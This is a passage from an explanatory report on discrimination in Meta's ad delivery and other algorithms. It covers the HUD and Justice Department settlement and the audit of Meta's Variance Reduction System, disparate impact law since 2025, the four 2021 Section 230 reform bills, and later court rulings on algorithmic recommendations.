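Skew by itself does not prove illegal discrimination. Ali and colleagues said so explicitly and warned that their results might not apply to other advertisements for the same jobs. To prove disparate treatment, a plaintiff would normally need evidence of intent, such as internal documents or a system that deliberately used a protected trait. Disparate impact fits the audits better, but the plaintiff must still show that a particular practice caused the harm, and the company can try to justify that practice.

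### The housing case and Meta's settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination on 28 March 2019 over its ad targeting tools and its ad delivery system. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that ad delivery created discrimination. Ali and colleagues published their first results six days later.

HUD referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued Meta and announced a settlement on the same day in June 2022. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits, but the case settled before any court ruled on this. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum and less than the company's revenue for one minute. According to the department, Meta also agreed to stop using the modified Lookalike tool for housing and to remove targeting options related to protected traits.

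The most important term required Meta to build its Variance Reduction System, which launched in January 2023. For each housing advertisement, the system compares the shares of men and women who see it with their shares of all recent advertising views on Meta within the targeted audience. If men would normally make up 50% of views but make up only 40% for the housing advertisement, the variance is 10 percentage points. The system does the same for race, which it estimates from surnames and zip codes.

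When the gap is too large, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the audience closer to the benchmark. In the earlier example, multiplying the employer's bid by 1.6 would raise the job's score for the woman from 0.15 to 0.21, just enough to beat the shoe shop. The software that makes these adjustments uses a summary of the user's data and the latest variance to predict which change will help, but it does not receive an individual's race or sex.

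Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% by sex for 91.7% of advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and by estimated race for 81% of them. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reported that an outside reviewer had confirmed that the company met its targets. But Meta paid the reviewer, who checked figures that Meta supplied and could not inspect the underlying data.

Imana and colleagues tested the system independently by running 36 pairs of advertisements for products such as golf equipment and hair care. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance always exceeded 10% without the system. With it, the variance was always below 10%, and below 5% in 15 cases. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the researchers could not see Meta's benchmark and estimated it from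 the results of the corrected advertisements. Still, audiences for very different products became more alike, which is what the system should achieve.

Alongside this improvement, advertisements with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw the advertisement less. The settlement also measures balance by views rather than by people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

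Meta had voluntarily extended the system to jobs and credit, where it seemed much weaker. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, about 43% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without any correction. They used only one advertisement for this comparison, but the result supports Robinson's view that a legal duty works better than a promise.

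That duty may have ended in June 2026, when court oversight was due to end. Neither the Justice Department nor Meta appears to have announced an extension. Without one, the numerical targets and outside review no longer bind Meta. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but anyone who wanted to enforce it would have to bring a new case.

### State and District of Columbia cases

Plaintiffs have made some progress under local law. Samantha Liapes, who was 48, sued Facebook in California in 2020, alleging that it had not shown her insurance advertisements because of her age and sex. In September 2023 a state appeals court revived her case and rejected Facebook's Section 230 defence, as The Verge Today's *Facebook biased ad algorithm aclu court* reported. California's main civil rights law for businesses generally requires plaintiffs to show intentional discrimination, and the court accepted that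 Liapes had alleged it, partly because Facebook knowingly used age and sex in its advertising tools.

A case in Washington, D.C. tests advertisement delivery more directly. In its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025), the Equal Rights Center accuses Meta of steering advertisements for for-profit colleges towards Black users. The group says white users disproportionately see advertisements for public universities, much as the 2024 education audit found. It is suing under the District's human rights and consumer protection laws, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*.

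In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss any part of the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Brookings calls the case the first against Meta over education advertising and one of the few to focus only on ad delivery. The District's human rights law covers discriminatory effects as well as intent, so the group may not need to prove that Meta meant to steer anyone. At this stage, though, the judge had to assume that the group's allegations were true.

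### Automated decisions outside advertising

In 2023 Robinson extended his argument to decisions about loans, housing, policing and medical care. He said that an automated mortgage system had charged Black and Hispanic borrowers higher rates, and that screening software had used obscure information about tenants' pasts to reject people who could pay the rent. He also warned that software trained on biased police records would predict more crime where officers already made more arrests. Some of his evidence was not about algorithms and described discrimination that could happen without software. For example, he cited an investigation that found lenders rejected people of colour more often than white applicants with similar finances.

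Robinson's best example was an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. He described the findings as if they came from two studies, but both descriptions match a single 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in *Science*. The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated high costs as a sign of serious illness. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores.

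Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected. They worked with the manufacturer to have the algorithm predict health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. They could find the cause and test a remedy because they had the algorithm's scores and the patients' medical records. Nobody outside Meta has comparable data for its advertising system.

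### Disparate impact since 2025

The hospital algorithm is a typical example of disparate impact, but the federal government has largely stopped pursuing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and by the end of September the EEOC had moved to close its pending ones. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The consumer finance regulator proposed dropping it from lending rules in November 2025, and HUD proposed withdrawing its disparate impact regulation for housing in January 2026.

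But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it, so workers and tenants can still sue. Protection is weaker against discrimination by recipients of federal money, because the Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot enforce the disparate impact rules that apply to them. If an agency withdraws those rules, nobody else can enforce them. The Court has never decided whether the main federal law on credit discrimination covers disparate impact.

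Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for government enforcement in advertising because people rarely know which advertisements they weren't shown. HUD and the Justice Department took more than three years to get from the housing charge to the Meta settlement, and few tenants could afford a similar case.

Critics argue that disparate impact encourages the racial decision-making that civil rights law is supposed to prevent. An employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results may start hiring by race to avoid one, as Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009. Critics also say that groups can have different outcomes for many reasons unrelated to a company's policy, and that laws against acting "because of" race were never meant to cover unintended effects. Supporters reply that unequal results alone are not enough to win a case, because the plaintiff must identify the practice that caused them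 and the defendant may justify it.

Critics object to Meta's system because it estimates people's race and changes bids to bring an advertisement's audience closer to a racial benchmark. But Meta's predictions were already affecting who saw the advertisement, and the benchmark comes from the audience the advertiser chose. Correcting the skew is also easier to defend than a hiring quota, because showing a job advertisement to another woman does not take the job from a man. The correction does raise costs, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reaches fewer people, which weakens this defence somewhat.

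The AI Civil Rights Act would settle much of this by statute. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in 2024, and he and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced it in December 2025. It would prohibit algorithms that cause unjustified disparate impact in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, credit and health care. It would also require independent evaluations before and after companies deploy them, much like the audits Robinson wanted, and let individuals sue. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

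## Section 230 reform and algorithmic amplification

The AI Civil Rights Act would create new rights to sue, whereas the bills Robinson endorsed in 2021 would only have removed a defence. Robinson argued that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sell content, since they choose which posts to promote and profit from what those posts contain. He thought they should be held responsible for the harm they cause, as other sellers are, and rejected any comparison with a carrier moving sealed packages. He also said Section 230 did not exist to nullify "sixty years of civil rights and consumer safety law".

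The comparison with sellers works in a case described in the House Energy and Commerce Committee staff's memorandum. A defective dog collar that a woman bought through Amazon blinded her in one eye. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Amazon's listing of the collar but not its role in selling it. The full court later set that opinion aside, and the parties settled. Posts are harder to treat as products because the same post may inform one reader and incite another, and because the First Amendment protects most posts.

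Robinson's point about civil rights law does not depend on this comparison. The Fair Housing Act bars newspapers from printing housing advertisements that state a racial preference, but in 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Craigslist from a suit over the same kind of advertisement. The immunity exempted a website from a rule that applied to print, whether or not Congress intended that result.

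### Amplified hate and disabled accounts

Robinson said the platforms amplify calls to violence, particularly against people of colour. He cited no study, but some reporting supports part of his claim. According to The Verge's *Facebook reportedly ignored its own research showing algorithms divided users*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation, Facebook executives were told in a 2018 internal report that the recommendation engine stoked division, but did little about it, partly because changes might reduce engagement and affect conservatives more. The Journal also described a 2016 presentation that attributed 64% of new memberships of extremist groups to Facebook's recommendation tools. Neither document measured how often Facebook promoted calls to violence, or whether anyone acted on them.

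His claim about Instagram comes from 2019 research that NBC News later uncovered. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* reported that users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to have their accounts disabled than users the app perceived as white. Employees said managers told them to stop studying the subject. But The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users* reported that the figure came from a test of proposed rules, and that Instagram adopted a modified version. The company called the original method flawed and barred its researchers from testing the modified rules, so the figure cannot show how Instagram treated Black users in 2021.

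Robinson said these users often lost their accounts "for just talking about the racism they face". Descriptions of the test do not explain why the software chose them. About two weeks before the hearing, MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021) reported that Black users had complained for years that Facebook removed their posts about racism.

The evidence on "race-blind" moderation is better. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) reported in *Facebook is overhauling its hate speech algorithms* that the policy had made Facebook more vigilant about slurs against white users while it deleted harmless posts by people of colour. They also reported that Facebook had begun rebuilding its software to concentrate on the worst attacks, which Robinson left out when he described the problem in the present tense a year later. His statement that Facebook deletes less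 than 5% of hate speech roughly matches an internal estimate of 3% to 5% in the documents Haugen disclosed.

### The four bills

The bills before the subcommittee would have removed immunity in different ways:

- The *Civil Rights Modernization Act of 2021*, Yvette Clarke's bill, covered only paid advertisements. Section 230 would no longer have limited claims under federal, state or local civil rights laws over the "targeting" of those advertisements.
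- The U.S. Senate's *SAFE TECH Act* (2021), the companion to the House bill, would have removed immunity where a platform had "accepted payment to make the speech available" or had helped to create or fund it. It also made exceptions for several kinds of claim, including discrimination, harassment and wrongful death.
- The *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* would have removed immunity when a "personalized recommendation" materially contributed to a physical or severe emotional injury. It exempted search results and services with five million or fewer monthly users.
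- The *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021) covered algorithmic ranking in only three kinds of lawsuit: those over conspiracies to violate civil rights, failures to prevent such conspiracies, and international terrorism. It exempted services with ten million or fewer monthly users and simple methods of sorting, such as by date.

### An apartment advertisement

Suppose a landlord pays Meta to advertise an apartment to everyone in a city, and Meta's delivery system shows the ad almost entirely to white users. A Black woman looking for a home never sees it and sues Meta under the Fair Housing Act. In 2021 Meta would have cited *Dyroff* and called its system a neutral tool. She would have answered that leaving her out was Meta's own decision, since the landlord had asked to reach everyone. It was unclear who would win.

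Clarke's bill would probably have settled it in her favour. The bill defined "targeting" as a platform's use of any technology, including an algorithm, "to deliver or show" a paid advertisement to a "particular subset of users" with a protected trait. Because this definition describes what the platform does, it covers ad delivery as well as ad targeting in the usual sense. White users count as such a subset because race is a protected trait for everyone. A supporter quoted in *Clarke Calls for Public Comment to Help Protect Civil Rights Online*, published by Rep. Clarke's office, also read the draft as applying to companies whose algorithms steer housing advertisements "away from users of color".

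Meta would have had one good argument left, which is that the phrase "to deliver" may imply a purpose. Meta could say its purpose was to find people likely to click, whatever their race. If a court agreed, the bill would cover only deliberate selection. Congress could have avoided the problem by referring to the result of delivery instead.

The SAFE TECH Act would have protected her better. The landlord paid for the advertisement, and payment alone would have removed Section 230 immunity. A separate exception, for conduct with a discriminatory "effect or consequence", would have applied even if the listing had been free.

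The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act would not have helped her, because she is complaining about something Meta failed to show her, and losing the chance to rent an apartment rarely causes physical or severe emotional injury. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act did not cover Fair Housing Act claims.

### A recommended post

Suppose a platform recommends an unpaid post urging attacks on Black churches to a man who has watched similar videos. He kills one worshipper and wounds another. In 2021, most federal courts would have followed *Force* and dismissed a lawsuit against the platform.

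Clarke's bill would have changed nothing because nobody paid for the post. Under the SAFE TECH Act, the family of the worshipper who died could have used the exception for wrongful death. The wounded worshipper would have needed another exception, perhaps the one for intimidation based on race.

The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act would have helped both of them. Despite its title, it did not require malice if the platform knew, or should have known, that it was making a personalised recommendation. The platform did not have to know that the content was harmful (National Law Review, 2021). It would have been harder to show that the recommendation materially contributed to the attack.

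The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act would probably not have helped either of them, because the gunman did not conspire with anyone and the attack was not international terrorism. Even if he had belonged to a group, a conspiracy claim would have required the platform to share the group's purpose, which Volokh (2021) thought would rarely happen. But a platform that knew of the group's plan and kept recommending the group's posts might have been liable for failing to help prevent the attack.

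| Bill | Would it remove immunity for the apartment advertisement? | Would it remove immunity for the recommended post? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Modernization Act | Yes, unless a court requires purpose | No |
| SAFE TECH Act | Yes | Yes for the death, uncertain for the survivor |
| Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act | No | Yes, if the recommendation materially contributed |
| Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act | No | Only for terrorism from abroad or a civil rights conspiracy |

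Of the four bills, only the SAFE TECH Act might have helped a Black user whose account Instagram had wrongly disabled. Its exception for discrimination applied to all of Section 230, including the protection for removing content. The user would still have needed a civil rights law that covers social media.

### "Sue for what?"

As in the Roommates.com case, a plaintiff who overcame Section 230 immunity could still lose. Matthew Wood, general counsel of the media policy group Free Press Action, told the subcommittee that anyone who wants people to be able to sue platforms must answer "sue for what?" *Written Testimony of Matthew F. Wood* (2021) explains that the First Amendment generally protects racist posts and election conspiracy theories. If a person may lawfully post something, a platform may generally host it, with or without Section 230.

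In *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, Franks (2021) agreed with Pallone that removing immunity is not the same as imposing liability. She also thought the right to sue was valuable even for plaintiffs who lose, because a lawsuit can uncover documents that help regulators, legislators and later plaintiffs. Such documents would be especially useful in cases about ad delivery, though a platform would have to pay for the process even if it had done nothing wrong.

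Wood's question is much harder to answer for the recommended post than for the apartment advertisement. The renter can rely on the Fair Housing Act, while the worshippers would have to show that the platform owed them a duty of care, that its recommendation caused the attack, and that the First Amendment did not protect the recommendation. Wood's group endorsed none of the bills, but it had praised the ideas in Clarke's.

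Wood preferred to make platforms liable as distributors, which would reverse part of *Zeran*. A platform would risk liability for content it knew to be harmful, for instance after a court had ruled against that content. Lawmakers would not have to define an algorithm, but the change would do little for either plaintiff. A ruling on the post might come only after the attack, and the apartment advertisement contains nothing unlawful. The renter would do better with Wood's other argument, that Section 230 already leaves platforms responsible for their own conduct.

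### Pressure to remove posts

Wood also warned that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid lawsuits, and that people of colour and other marginalised speakers would suffer most. A single post earns a platform very little, so deleting it is usually cheaper than defending it in court. He objected particularly to the SAFE TECH Act, which would have removed immunity when someone sought a court order to remove material likely to cause irreparable harm. Platforms would then have a reason to delete the material before a judge considered it.

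The bill's wording on payment also worried Volokh, because it might cover everything on a site that sells advertisements or subscriptions. He thought free services funded by advertising would keep their immunity but paid hosts such as WordPress would lose it. YouTube might also lose it, because it shares advertising revenue with video creators.

Many of Robinson's usual allies had similar concerns. Fight for the Future (2021), a digital rights group, complained that no Democrat on the committee had acknowledged a letter from more than 70 organisations about the dangers of changing Section 230. The Leadership Conference's *Statement to House Energy and Commerce Committee on Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021) urged caution. Wood quoted Robinson's October 2020 statement that Section 230 "plays a critical role" in an internet where groups like Color Of Change can organise, but was never meant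 as a loophole in civil rights law.

Franks answered that online abuse also silences people. Its targets close their accounts, journalists avoid controversial subjects, and some people decide not to run for office. She added that newspapers and broadcasters continue to publish even though people can sue them. But a newspaper's editors can read every article before it appears, which is impossible with billions of posts.

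Robinson's evidence about Instagram strengthens Wood's warning. If automated moderation already makes more mistakes about Black users, a law that encourages more of it could increase those mistakes. Clarke's bill carried less of this risk because it covered only paid advertisements. Its weak point was political advertising, because the bill also removed immunity under laws against misleading voters. Volokh expected platforms to respond by refusing to target any political advertisement that someone might dispute.

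### Personalised feeds

Volokh objected that the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act would make feeds worse for everyone. He predicted that platforms would recommend whatever was generally popular, or material from large media companies that could promise to cover any damages. A hip-hop fan, for example, would get the most popular songs regardless of genre, and amateur musicians would find it harder to reach an audience.

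Lyons (2021), in *Assessing Proposed Reforms to the Twenty-Six Words that Created the Internet*, compared this to the early television networks, whose bland programmes for a mass audience left little for minorities. He also thought lawyers would exploit vague terms such as "materially contributes", as they had with a 1991 law on automated telephone calls. Lawsuits under that law rose from 351 in 2010 to 4,638 in 2016. EFF, another digital rights group, preferred a strong privacy law and more competition, and Robinson wanted both too.

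Platforms cannot always tell in advance which recommendations will contribute to a serious injury, even if, as the bill's defenders could argue, music recommendations hardly ever do. Volokh gave the example of defamation, which can cause severe emotional injury even when a post looks ordinary.

Franks also thought it was a mistake to focus on algorithms, but she wanted to go further. She proposed limiting the immunity to speech that the First Amendment protects, and denying it to any platform that encourages or earns money from the speech, or is deliberately indifferent to unlawful material. Since most large platforms earn money from users' posts, her version would leave them with much less protection than any of the four bills would.

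### Republican fears of censorship

Republicans were more concerned about what platforms removed. In testimony published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Kara Frederick argued that reform should lead to "less censorship, not more". She said officials and companies used words such as "harm" and "misinformation" too loosely, and pointed out that platforms had suppressed the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory before it became acceptable to debate. She also cited a conservative group's count that Facebook and Twitter censored Republican members of Congress 53 times as often as Democrats. The ratio alone does not prove bias, because it does not show how often each party's members broke the rules.

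Frederick wanted platforms to lose immunity when they removed posts for their political views. The Washington Times (2021) described the disagreement over censorship as a major barrier to any new law. A Republican draft would have allowed states to ban political discrimination by large platforms. Volokh noticed that the SAFE TECH Act might also allow such bans by accident, because its exception for discrimination covered any "protected class" in state law, and a state could make political opinion a protected class.

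Franks replied that the platforms have First Amendment rights of their own, including the right to refuse to host or associate with particular speech. If so, removing Section 230 would make it easier to sue over political removals, but not necessarily to win.

### Congress since the hearing

None of the four bills became law. The Civil Rights Modernization Act and the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act lapsed on 3 January 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected Civil Rights Modernization Act of 2021 (H.R.3184)* and its entry on the second bill. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB2154*. House members reintroduced the SAFE TECH Act in February 2023, but Congress Docket shows no action after its referral to committee that March. Clarke's newer bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, would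 settle the question Wood raised.

Later proposals have been more drastic. In May 2024 Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican, proposed ending Section 230 after 2025 to force Congress and the companies to agree on a replacement. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 after two years.

Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced a narrower bill in November 2025 that is closer to what Robinson wanted. It would require large social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent their recommendation algorithms from causing foreseeable injury or death, and would let injured people sue. Both 2025 bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

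Congress did act on one of Franks's other recommendations. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request. The act did not amend Section 230.

### The courts since the hearing

Courts have been most receptive to Robinson's argument about advertising. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived a suit by Rosemarie Vargas, who said that a white friend saw more advertisements than she did when both made the same housing search on Facebook. The court held that Facebook's targeting tools had made it a co-developer of the content, much like Roommates.com in an earlier case. The decision does not bind other courts, but a California appeals court reached a similar result that year in Liapes v. Facebook.

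Courts have also accepted a version of his argument about products when the complaint concerns how an app works. The 2021 ruling on Snapchat's speed filter was an early example. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit by a young woman who said the design of their services had addicted her as a child. Plaintiffs in these cases avoid Section 230 by separating the design from what other users post, which is difficult when the complaint is that an algorithm promoted a hateful post.

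The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations. The question came before it in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the case about Google and ISIS, which it decided in 2023 on the same day as a similar case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*. In *Taamneh*, the Court held that hosting ISIS posts and recommending them through an algorithm that treated all content alike did not amount to aiding a terrorist attack. The Gonzalez family's claim was likely to fail for the same reason, so the Court declined to rule on Section 230. The result bore out Wood's warning that plaintiffs could overcome the immunity and still have no claim.

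In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws restricting content moderation, the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. That view supported Franks's reply to Frederick. The Court did not decide whether it also applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, soon applied this reasoning against a platform. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, they are not information that someone else provided, so Section 230 does not protect them. This is very close to Robinson's argument that platforms should be held responsible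 for what they choose to promote.

Other courts have disagreed in cases about racist violence. The daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine Black people whom Dylann Roof murdered at a Charleston church in 2015, said that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise Roof. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, ruled that arranging and recommending posts is part of publishing and that Section 230 barred her injury claims. It also found the link between Facebook's conduct and the murders too weak. Her separate claim of a civil rights conspiracy also failed, so even the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act might not have saved her case.

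Families of the ten Black people murdered at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 made similar claims against several platforms. A trial judge let the claims proceed, but a New York appeals court dismissed them 3–2 in July 2025. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protects recommendations if they count as publishing other people's posts, and the First Amendment protects them if they are the platform's own expression.

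That reasoning is a serious problem for Robinson's theory. The more deliberately a platform chooses what to promote, the easier it is to treat the result as the platform's own conduct, but also as its own speech. Wood had already offered a partial answer in 2021, when he pointed out that people can sue over defamation even though the First Amendment limits such suits. On that view, a recommendation can be speech and still lead to liability if the plaintiff can identify a legal wrong.
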